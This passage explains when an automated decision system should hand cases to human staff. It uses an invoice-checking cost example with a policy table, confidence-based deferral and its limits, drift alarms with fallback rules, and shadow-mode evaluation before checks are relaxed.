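For the invoice company, suppose a wrong decision costs €200 and a manual check costs €5 and is always right. The program should hand over to staff any invoice with more than a 2.5% chance of error. It is better to compare this limit with the separate error rates for the two kinds of invoice than with the overall rate of 4.45%, which would suggest that staff should check everything.

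| Policy, per 1,000 invoices | Cost of checks | Cost of errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check nothing | €0 | €8,900 | €8,900 |
| Check everything | €5,000 | €0 | €5,000 |
| Check only foreign invoices | €500 | €900 | €1,400 |

The program can instead hand a case to staff whenever its confidence is low. This works if its confidence is lower on the cases it gets wrong, but the Go program KataGo estimated its chance of winning at over 99% in games it was about to lose. Confidence is least dependable when conditions change, so a company also needs a rule that doesn't rely on it, such as sending staff every invoice from a new source until they have audited enough of them.

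The slower method depends on the system. For code, Campos and colleagues suggest running tests or asking a stronger model. Their predictors detect hard problems better than individual mistakes, so it makes sense to hand over every program written for a suspect problem. A software agent can read back what it has just saved. If a drift alarm on a bank's fraud model is unexplained, the bank can switch to an older, simpler rule while engineers look for the cause. *WATCH* (2025) combines several of these steps, adapting to mild changes automatically and raising an alarm for severe ones.

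Handing cases over to staff also produces the new outcomes that the other methods lack. While staff check the foreign invoices, the program can keep making its own decisions on them without anyone acting on those decisions. If its developers retrain it and it then gets 119 independent foreign invoices right in a row, the company can be 95% confident that its error rate on them is below 2.5%, and can stop checking every one.
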